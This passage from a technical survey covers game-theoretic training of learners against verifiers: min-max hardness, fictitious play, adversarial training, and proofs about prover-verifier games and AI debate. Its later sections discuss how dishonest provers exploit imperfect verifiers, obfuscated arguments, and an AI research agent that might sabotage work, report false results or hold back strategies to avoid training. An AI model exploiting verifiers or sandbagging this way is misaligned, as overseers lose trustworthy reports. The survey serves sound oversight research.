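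Optimistic methods get a similar effect without the trial step. They use twice the current slope minus the previous one, in effect guessing that the slope will keep changing as it just did. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reviews results showing that, in zero-sum games, plain gradient steps and multiplicative weights can fail to converge in the last iterate, but their optimistic versions converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) extends the result for optimistic multiplicative weights to convex-concave payoffs, for a small enough constant step size.

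A payoff is convex-concave if it is bowl-shaped (or flat) in the minimising player's variables and dome-shaped (or flat) in the maximising player's. This is a strong assumption for neural networks, whose losses are usually neither convex nor concave.

### When there is no measure of progress

If the payoff is not convex-concave, the game may have no equilibrium in which each player keeps to a single strategy. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1. The minimising player chooses x to match y, and the maximising player chooses y to be as far from x as possible, so at least one of them can always do better by moving.

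They therefore look for something weaker, a point where neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by a small move. If the payoff is smooth and the moves are small enough, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. They also prove that any method that uses only values of the payoff and its gradient can need exponentially many evaluations. In ordinary minimization, the number needed to find the corresponding point grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

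This proof requires joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Such constraints can make a game hard by themselves. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), when the two players have different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff. But a verifier's weights don't normally restrict which weights a prover may have. The case without joint constraints is therefore more natural here, and it remained open.

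*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled the question by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard when each player has its own limits. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then proved that the exponential number of evaluations is also unavoidable in this case. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when each player controls only one number, some functions force any deterministic method to make on the order of 1/√ε evaluations. For ε of one millionth, that is on the order of a thousand evaluations, whereas repeatedly halving an interval would reach the same precision in 20 steps.

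In minimization, each sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss, so the process can't return to an earlier point. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's result indicates that gradient play between two opponents has no comparable measure of progress in general, which fits the cycling that people see in practice. These are worst-case results, so a particular training run may still converge, but no efficient method can guarantee convergence for every smooth payoff unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

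### Responding to the whole history

One remedy for cycling is to remember past opponents. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, each player assumes that the opponent will use each strategy as often as it has so far, and plays a best response to that mixture.

Suppose that in the proof-checking game both players start with A and repeat their last choice when two options tie. The learner chooses A once, then B 6 times, then A 14 times, then B 22 times, and each later run is eight rounds longer than the one before. The learner never stops switching, but the overall proportions of A and B converge. After 931 rounds, it has chosen A 47% of the time and B 53%.

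Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these proportions lead to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Her proof assumes exact best responses and guarantees only a very slow rate. When each player has ten strategies, it guarantees that the gap (the total the players could gain by changing strategy) shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/18). In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2) for every finite zero-sum game.

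*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted this for the case where an adversary breaks ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then found a game with ten strategies per player in which the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first step. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed games with a rate of t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2, using (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player. When k = 10, each player has 116 strategies, and halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

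*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t in continuous time. The slowness therefore comes from playing in discrete rounds.

Robinson's theorem also does not hold outside zero-sum games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which one side's gain is not always the other's loss and fictitious play never converges to equilibrium. Prover-verifier games such as the one in Anil and colleagues are not zero-sum either, because both sides want the verifier to accept a true claim.

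### Double oracle and imperfect best responses

The double oracle method instead stores a list of strategies for each player and computes an exact equilibrium of the small game that allows only the listed strategies. Each player then searches all its strategies for a best response to the opponent's part of that equilibrium and adds that response to its own list. When neither search finds an improvement, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

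In the proof-checking game, suppose both lists start with only A. The learner's best response is B, so the learner adds B to its list. The learner now always hides the error in B, so the verifier adds B as well. The small game is now the full game, its equilibrium is the even split, and the method stops.

For finite games, the method always stops, as CEGIS does with a finite class, because every round that finds an improvement adds at least one new strategy. But *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of states grows linearly with k and the method can take at least 2^(k−1) rounds, even though some equilibrium uses just two strategies per player. This happens when the method makes unlucky choices among tied best responses and tied equilibria.

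An inexact search weakens the guarantee. If each search comes within ε of the best response, the method stops at a point where neither player can gain more than ε. A similar bound holds for the average strategies. If the learner's regret is r and the verifier's response in each round is within ε of the best, the players could gain at most r + ε in total against the average strategies.

These bounds are useful only if ε is known. Suppose the learner's search never finds that it could hide the error in B. The double oracle method then stops in the first round with a verifier that always checks A. Within the loop, this looks the same as a true equilibrium, but anyone who later puts an error in B will get it accepted.

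### Why CEGIS doesn't cycle

CEGIS would cycle too if the learner stored only the latest counterexample. In the earlier run on the larger of x and y, (0, 1) refuted the first candidate, "x", and (1, 0) refuted the second, "y". The learner would then need only a program that works on (1, 0), and "x" does, so it would propose "x" again. The verifier would return (0, 1), and the loop would alternate between the two programs forever, even though the verifier is always right.

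When the learner in CEGIS stores every counterexample, the set of candidates that fit them all can only shrink. This gives CEGIS a measure of progress, which gradient play lacks.

Remembering past counterexamples is enough for CEGIS because a correct program passes on every input, so it fits any list of genuine counterexamples. In the proof-checking game, no hiding place works against every verifier. Once the learner has met one verifier that checks A and another that checks B, it can't beat both with the same choice and can only do well against a mixture of them. Fictitious play and double oracle therefore keep a record of past opponents without requiring the learner to beat every one.

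Kirchner and colleagues use this kind of memory in their prover-verifier game by training each verifier on solutions from earlier provers. Training against old opponents helps to stop two players from cycling, but giving old rounds too much weight makes it harder for them to settle. Cai, Farina and colleagues argue in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) that a learning rule has to forget the past for its current strategy to converge quickly.

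### The gradient in adversarial training

In adversarial training, the classifier is the learner and the attack is the verifier. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the goal as a min-max problem. For weights θ, an input x with label y, a loss L, and a set S of allowed changes δ to the input, the classifier should minimize the average over the data of

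φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Training runs the attack to find a harmful δ, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on x + δ. The adjustment treats δ as fixed, even though the worst δ changes with the weights.

Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is legitimate. As stated in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020), if S is compact (for example, a closed and bounded set), the gradient of the loss is continuous, and exactly one δ achieves the maximum, then the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss with δ held fixed at that value. If several values of δ tie for the maximum, the slope of φ in any direction is the largest of the loss's slopes in that direction across those values.

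Madry and colleagues concluded that the gradient at any one of the tied changes gives a direction that reduces φ. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains why this can fail. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both zero, and two attacks give losses of 1 + 3u + v and 1 − 2u + v, so both losses equal 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 against the first attack sets u to −0.3 and v to −0.1. This cuts the first loss to 0 but raises the second to 1.5, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.5. Lowering v alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

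Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) acknowledge in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the theorem does not strictly apply to most attacks on neural networks, because they don't find the exact maximum. An attack still gives nearly the right gradient if it finds a δ very close to a unique worst one. If it finds some other δ with nearly the same loss, the gradient may be very different, as in the example.

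Madry and colleagues argue that a weaker attack still helps, because the theorem applies to the smaller set of changes where the attack finds the maximum. Training then reduces the worst loss within that set, but the loss from changes that the attack misses can stay high or even rise.

### Alternating best responses can fail even with a perfect attack

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) show that adversarial training can cycle even when the attack is exact. Their linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. The features are independent within each class, and each has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other. The attack can shift every feature by up to ε. They call a feature non-robust if ε is at least |μ|, because the attack can then cancel or reverse the feature's average relationship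 with the class.

Suppose μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack shifts its mean in class +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. The classifier retrains on the attacked data and gives the feature a negative weight. The best attack now raises the mean to 0.03, so the classifier goes back to a positive weight. The cycle repeats, with the classifier and the attacker each making the best response to the other's last move.

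To prove that the weights never converge, Balcan and colleagues must also show that the classifier keeps relying on these features. They show this for data with one robust feature that is right only some of the time and many non-robust features, each with bounded variance and a mean below ε/2. The proof requires a large enough number of non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights.

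The same game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. The attack at equilibrium shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so the feature averages zero in both classes and carries no information about the class. The attacks in the cycle shift a feature by more than its mean, which makes it informative again, but it then indicates the opposite class.

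Training can also reach the solution by accounting for the attack in advance. For a linear classifier, the worst attack has a formula, which can be put into the loss and minimized directly. The classifier then acts like the leader in a Stackelberg game. Balcan and colleagues prove that this method also gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. In their simulation with 2,000 features, alternating training gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, whereas the direct method gave 70% on both.

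They also found, to their surprise, that the two methods performed about equally well on images of handwritten digits when the classifier took only one gradient step per attack, and that alternating training got worse with more steps. Danskin's theorem may explain both results. A single gradient step against a fresh exact attack is a gradient step on the worst-case loss itself, so the two methods make essentially the same update. More steps against the same attack move the classifier towards a best response to an outdated attack.

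### Learning from perfect and imperfect attacks

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) uses stored counterexamples in adversarial training, as CEGIS does in its own loop. The learner doesn't know which changes the attacker may make to an input. It can only submit a classifier and a labelled example to an attack oracle. A perfect oracle either returns an allowed change that makes the classifier wrong or correctly reports that there is none.

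Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training examples one by one and sends the current classifier to the oracle. It stores every successful attack with its correct label and updates the classifier on the whole collection. It stops when it gets through all the examples without a successful attack. Ordinary adversarial training instead generates new attacks against the current model and usually discards the old ones. Montasser and colleagues say they know of no formal guarantee that this method produces a model that resists future attacks, even from the same attack algorithm.

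The guarantee for CycleRobust depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some classifier in the class is always right. It is four for the sixteen thresholds in the earlier example. If the learner always proposes the middle remaining threshold, each counterexample rules out at least half of those remaining, so the learner makes at most four wrong proposals. A learner that chooses badly can make up to 15.

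Suppose the class has Littlestone dimension d and contains a classifier that resists every allowed attack. With an optimal learner, CycleRobust then stores at most d successful attacks before it stops. It makes about d oracle calls per training example. Given enough training examples, in proportion to d, the final classifier also resists attacks on most new examples from the same source. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a different algorithm still keeps the error rate under attack to at most about twice the best possible.

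These results require the dimension d to be finite, which is a serious restriction. For threshold classifiers, d grows with the logarithm of the number of possible thresholds, so it is infinite when the threshold can be any real number. An attacker can then keep finding inputs in the shrinking gap between the classifier's threshold and the true one. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with a perfect attack oracle and no other knowledge of the allowed changes can succeed if and only if d is finite.

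With an imperfect attack, the learner keeps proposing classifiers until one survives enough attacks in a row on new examples. For the sixteen thresholds, it goes through at most five classifiers. If each must survive about 460 attacks, then with probability at least 95%, the same attack will succeed against the accepted classifier on at most 1% of new examples. As with Angluin's random tests, the guarantee is limited. It covers only the attack used in training, which must not change over time, and a stronger attack may succeed far more often.

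The learner can do better if it keeps learning after release. Montasser and colleagues prove that if a learner updates after every successful attack, at most d attacks will succeed, even if the attacker changes its methods. This again assumes that some classifier in the class resists all the attacks. The learner also has to find out about each successful attack and the correct label for the input, which may be realistic for a model that runs on its developer's servers and whose mistakes are discovered later.

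## Proofs about prover-verifier games and debate: what holds at equilibrium

When a prover and a verifier both train, they may never reach an equilibrium, and if they do, the verifier's verdicts can still be wrong. Most theorems about prover-verifier games and debate address the second risk by giving conditions under which the verifier accepts true claims and rejects false ones at equilibrium.

### Error rates and repeated checks

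*Neural Interactive Proofs* requires a valid protocol's completeness error (its chance of rejecting a properly argued true claim) and soundness error (its highest chance of accepting a false one) to sum to less than one. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts every claim with probability p has errors of 1 − p and p, which sum to one. If the sum is below one, the verdict carries some information about whether the claim is true, and repeating the protocol can make the verdict more reliable.

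Suppose a verifier accepts properly argued true claims 95% of the time and false ones at most 35% of the time. If it runs ten times and accepts only when all ten runs pass, it accepts a false claim at most about 0.003% of the time, but it rejects 40% of true claims. If it requires only seven passes out of ten, it rejects 0.1% of true claims and accepts at most 2.6% of false ones.

As with repeated tests of a program, these figures hold only if the errors are independent. A trained network usually gives the same score to the same message, so if some message fools it on 2% of false claims, repetition doesn't reduce the risk on those claims. The formal soundness error is then 100%, however rare that message is in test data, because soundness error is defined for the worst-case claim and prover.

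### Who moves first

Anil and colleagues show that whether the equilibria are good depends on the order of play. Suppose half the number puzzles in a set have a solution. The prover sends a filled-in grid and is rewarded if the verifier answers that the puzzle has a solution, whether or not it does. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and it can check a proposed solution but can't find one itself.

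If the verifier moves first, it can commit to answering "yes" only when the grid obeys the rules. The prover's best response is to send a real solution whenever there is one.

If the prover moves first, it does better by sending nothing useful. Each side's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to that side's target answer. Suppose the prover commits to sending real solutions, and the verifier responds by giving "yes" a probability of 99% when the grid is right and 1% when it isn't. The prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the prover instead sends the same blank grid every time, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss falls to about 0.69.

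| Order of play | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first and sees the problem later | Yes | Yes | Nothing, under the theorem's assumptions |
| Both choose at once, then see the problem | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
| Prover first, then verifier, then the problem | No | No | The prover hides all information |
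| Verifier sees the problem before choosing | No | No | The verifier picks the constant answer that is right for that problem and never learns to check |

The first row assumes that some available verifier is complete and sound with no errors at all.

### Provers that write whole solutions

Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their game with helpful and sneaky provers. The helpful prover always earns more for a correct solution than for a wrong one, and the reverse is true for the sneaky prover. Among solutions that fit a prover's role, the more convincing one earns more. The verifier's loss is zero only if its scores match the correctness of everything the two provers produce. The theorem assumes that the provers can be any deterministic functions from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution.

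Under their Theorem 1, the verifier-first Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If a protocol is complete and sound, the helpful prover already gets the maximum score, the sneaky prover gets zero for every wrong solution it could write, and the verifier makes no errors, so no player can do better. For the converse, suppose the verifier has zero loss at equilibrium but would give a positive score to some wrong solution. The sneaky prover could score higher by switching to that solution, so the players weren't at an equilibrium. A similar argument rules out an equilibrium in which the helpful prover answers wrongly.

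The second direction assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. If every available verifier accepts the same wrong solution, the game may still have an equilibrium, but the protocol at that equilibrium is not sound. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when training can't stop the verifier from accepting some wrong solution.

Kim and Lee, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, extend the result to a fixed solver whose answers may be wrong. A faithful translator has to present the solver's answer convincingly, and a sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, argues for a different one. Their theorem equates verifier-first equilibria with three conditions:

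- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts its translation whenever that answer is correct.
- The verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

The theorem does not cover the solver's accuracy. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator argues for the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

Their proof assumes that a perfect classifier is among the available verifiers. Since correctness here depends only on the final answer, a perfect classifier would have to identify the correct answer to every problem, so it would not need a proof. A weaker assumption is enough, namely that some verifier accepts at least one proof of each correct answer and no proof of a wrong one. Even this is a demanding requirement for a small model checking a large one.

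### When no verifier is perfect

Proposition 7 of *Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Hammond and Adam-Day, appears to contradict Anil and colleagues. It states that a verifier-first equilibrium in the same type of game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol.

Their example has four inputs, 0 to 3, and the claim is true for the odd ones. In one valid protocol, the prover sends "1" for true claims and "0" for false ones. The verifier always accepts "1", accepts "0" with probability 3/8, and would accept "2" with probability 5/8. The completeness error is zero and the soundness error is 5/8. The protocol is valid but not an equilibrium, because the prover could do better by sending "2" on input 2.

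The other half of the published example fails because, in the equilibrium it describes, the prover sends "3" on input 3 when it could send "1", which every verifier rule in the example accepts. A simpler game shows that the conclusion is still right. In that game, the verifier ignores the prover and picks one of three rules at random, with probabilities it chooses in advance.

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
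|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, true | 49% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Rare, true | 1% | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Common, false | 49% | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Rare, false | 1% | Accept | Reject | Reject |

If the verifier uses each rule with equal probability, it accepts every true claim two times in three and every false claim one time in three, which makes the protocol valid. But average loss is lowest when the verifier uses rule A 96% of the time and the other two 2% each. It then accepts rare false claims 96% of the time and rare true ones 4% of the time.

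The two results differ in what they assume about the verifier. Anil and colleagues assume that an error-free verifier exists, so a verifier with an average loss of zero must be right on every input that ever occurs. Hammond and Adam-Day allow every verifier to make some errors, so a verifier can have a low average loss and still perform terribly on rare inputs, which a prover will look for.

Allowing a small soundness error also lets a protocol prove more. Interactive proofs whose soundness error must be exactly zero reach only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Allowing a small error extends them to PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

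Hammond and Adam-Day propose a different game in which the verifier minimizes its worst completeness error plus its worst soundness error. They prove that a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of this game. The result nearly restates the definition, because they set the tolerance in "approximate" so that the verifier meets it exactly when its two errors sum to less than one. It identifies the right quantity to minimize, but a finite sample of problems may not contain the worst case.

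### Debate before an ideal judge

Debate gives the judge a second source of information. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a board game within 20 moves, with 10 options at each move. An exhaustive check would cover 10^20 lines of play. In a debate, one side plays White's moves and the other plays Black's, and the judge only has to check the final position of one game. If White can force a win, a perfect player will reach it whatever Black does, and if White can't, a perfect opponent will prevent it.

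Irving, Christiano and Amodei used this idea to prove that debate can settle every question in PSPACE with a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work. A judge who reads one argument, with no opponent to challenge it, can settle only questions in NP. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, note that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which makes it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of a term halfway through. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also shows that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

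All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always find the best move, and a judge who is always right about the last step.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters can't always find the best move, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, has to choose an interval to challenge, and Alice then divides that one into ten.

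Both know Alice is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But finding the bad interval amounts to factoring the number, and no known method does that efficiently on an ordinary computer. If Bob guesses in each of six rounds, and one interval in ten is bad each time, he catches the error in one debate in a million.

Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. It came up in experiments with human debaters before there was a theory of it. In a training loop, a false answer can therefore win nearly every time, even when the opponent is honest and the judge never makes a mistake.

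Doubly efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob looks for a wrong step, which takes about as much work as producing the argument, and the judge checks only the step in dispute. Hammond and Adam-Day report that, under suitable assumptions, this method verifies any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of questions to the human judge. The drawback is the length of the argument. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, including the parts that nobody disputes.

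### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short, branching debates, but Bob now only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the error.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
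3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what that implies for the main claim.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate moves down to it and repeats steps 2 to 4.
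6. In the last round, the judge decides a claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's verdict.

The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 90%, and Alice says that this is too high. She splits the claim into three subclaims that must all be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 95%, treating them as independent. The original claim then has a probability of only about 86%, so Alice gains about 0.04 on average, multiplied by the weight for that round.

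In the example with the large number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely, which fits his opening view that the number is not prime. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten subclaims a 90% probability of being true. Alice can't tell which subclaim is false either, so on average she gains nothing by betting against any of them. Under the older rules Bob loses if he can't find the error, but here Alice has to find an error in his probabilities.

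### Stability, and the true claims it excludes

A dishonest Bob can exploit the new rules. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with ten steps, each made up of ten smaller steps, all of them necessary. Bob claims that the proof is certainly wrong because exactly one of the hundred smaller steps is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His probability for the whole proof is off by 100 percentage points, but his probability for each smaller step is off by only 1 percentage point.

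The theorem therefore requires stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a literature review in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. If 40 of 60 studies are favourable, ten of those 40 have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 if 400 of 600 studies were favourable.

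The designer chooses ρ in advance and weights each round's reward ρ times as heavily as the previous round's. With d levels of subclaims, the starting reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and two levels, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. An honest Alice would earn only 0.01 against the Bob who spreads his doubt over a hundred steps.

The main theorem has two parts.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim in her split and the split is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful.
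- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a bounded factor.

The completeness proof tracks Bob's error from level to level when an honest Alice always moves to the subclaim on which he is most wrong. Stability limits how fast the error can shrink, and the rising rewards make up for the shrinkage. With ρ = 4 and two levels, if Bob misstates the first probability by e in either direction, he gains e/64 at the start and loses at least e/16 later.

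For soundness, the proof constructs probabilities for Bob that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. Whenever she can tell the difference, a correction brings the probabilities closer to the truth, and only a limited number of corrections are possible. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small.

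The protocol needs stability only for completeness. If every split that Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true and both debaters know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments that rest on unstable splits. This failure most obviously affects mathematical proofs, so the researchers suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

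An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong under that definition. Three further authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) strengthens the soundness guarantee of prover-estimator debate. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way, and wins only on average over the questions. The newer protocol gives Bob a fixed honest strategy that wins with overwhelming probability on each question where Alice is wrong. How many questions it can settle still depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to its subclaims, measured by the same quantity as ρ.

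### Judges who make mistakes

The debate theorems treat the judge as an oracle, a black box whose answers define what is correct. If human judges consistently accept some false statement, the theorems still hold, but what counts as correct includes the mistake. At equilibrium, Alice then gives the answer that follows from the judges' error, so the debate converges to a wrong answer.

Several papers from 2026 partly relax the assumption. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes a judge who may answer the same question differently each time. The debaters argue about the probability of each step, and the verifier settles disputes by consulting the judge. The guarantee covers computations in which a small change in the judge's answer probabilities has a limited effect on the result. This analysis handles an inconsistent judge, but it still treats any consistent bias in the judge's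 answers as the truth.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the human the verifier and allows for mistakes in how they carry out checks. Its guarantees depend on two error rates for each round, which are how often the check would pass a false claim and how often the human performs it wrongly. Anyone applying the method must supply both rates, which are hard to measure when the prover is looking for claims that confuse people.

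*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites results showing that no protocol can efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box, such as human judgement, even when dishonest provers have limited computing power. Suppose an answer is "yes" if at least one of a million human judgements is "yes". If only one is, a verifier that can ask for only a few of them will probably miss it. The paper avoids this limit by considering only robust computations, a restriction that serves much the same purpose as stability.

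### From an equilibrium to a training run

An equilibrium theorem describes a pair of strategies. Showing that a training method finds them requires a convergence theorem, and few of those exist for these games.

Anil and colleagues prove convergence for a very small game. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and wants the verifier to answer "1". It can't send the message "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can always send one of several meaningless messages. They prove that if both sides follow gradient descent at the same time with reasonable step sizes, the prover learns to send "1" whenever it can and the verifier learns to trust only that message. This holds from any starting point that gives every allowed message some probability. If the prover moves first instead, it ends up sending only meaningless messages. If the verifier moves first, which is the variant with the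 best equilibria, they prove only local convergence, from a starting point already near the solution.

The game has a proof that nobody can forge, so the verifier has no flaw for the prover to find. Anil and colleagues warn that they don't know how provers and verifiers behave at approximate equilibria, and training is likely to reach only approximate ones.

The results for larger games are weaker. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a proof that training converges locally to a verifier-first equilibrium if the prover learns much faster than the verifier and the verifier's update takes the prover's reaction into account. Computing that update requires inverting a matrix with a row for every weight in the prover, which is impractical for a large network. An approximation that takes less computation may not converge. Kirchner and colleagues say they cannot guarantee finding an equilibrium efficiently,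 and they aim for an approximate local one. Kim and Lee do not prove anything about convergence.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice leads and Bob follows. The judging rules are fixed before either of them moves, so this order doesn't bring back the problem of a prover who moves first and hides all information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at every approximate equilibrium with this order of play, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The conditions are strict. For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and two levels, Alice must be able to answer all the subclaims on all but one question in 6,400, and stability must hold just as often. Both players must also be within about 0.00016 of their best possible payoff, in a game where the payoff from a single debate can exceed 1.

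The proof's method for constructing Bob can't be used to train him, because each step needs the correct answers, which could take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and is fairly small, but not whether gradient descent would find him. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always trains against a strong opponent. It also suggests judging success by Alice's average payoff. That works only if Bob is close to his best response, since a dishonest Alice can score just as well against a weak Bob.

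### What a safety case would still have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, with prover-estimator debate as the main example. The safety case depends on much more than the equilibrium theorem.

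- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. Flat rewards are evidence of a local one, where small changes don't help, but a very different strategy might still do better. The only evidence that Buhl and colleagues offer that the global one is within reach is that efficient methods exist for small games whose strategies fit in a table, and they call this evidence weak.
- The debaters have explored enough. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce it. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't holding back good counterarguments. Buhl and colleagues state that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee.
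- The judge's systematic errors are bounded. This applies both to the human judges and to the model that imitates them during training. Nobody knows what level of error is low enough.
- The form of the debate favours the truth. Alice might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate has no defence against this, unlike debate with cross-examination.
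- Small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. This is the stability condition again, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for its evidence blank.
- The agent stays honest in use. The sketch relies on continued debate training after deployment, because new tasks may differ from the training tasks and the agent may behave differently once training stops.
- A few errors can't cause a disaster. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, which the company resets regularly, and important results go through repeated debates.

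Buhl and colleagues expect random judge errors to average out during training, but this can take many debates. In the example with ρ = 4 and two levels, an honest Alice earns only 1/64 per debate. If judge errors and random draws give her payoff a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of her average payoff falls to 1/64 only after about 1,000 debates. Systematic errors don't shrink with more debates, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to establish. They don't think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

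## Proofs about reinforcement learning from a verifier that errs

In most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier stays fixed while the language model learns, so the two can't keep adapting to each other as two learners can. The main question is how the verifier's errors affect what the model ends up learning. Theory answers this fairly completely for random errors, but much less so for errors that the model can learn to exploit.

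The proofs mostly concern GRPO with rewards of 1 or 0, where an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other answers in its group.

### An equation for the share of wrong answers

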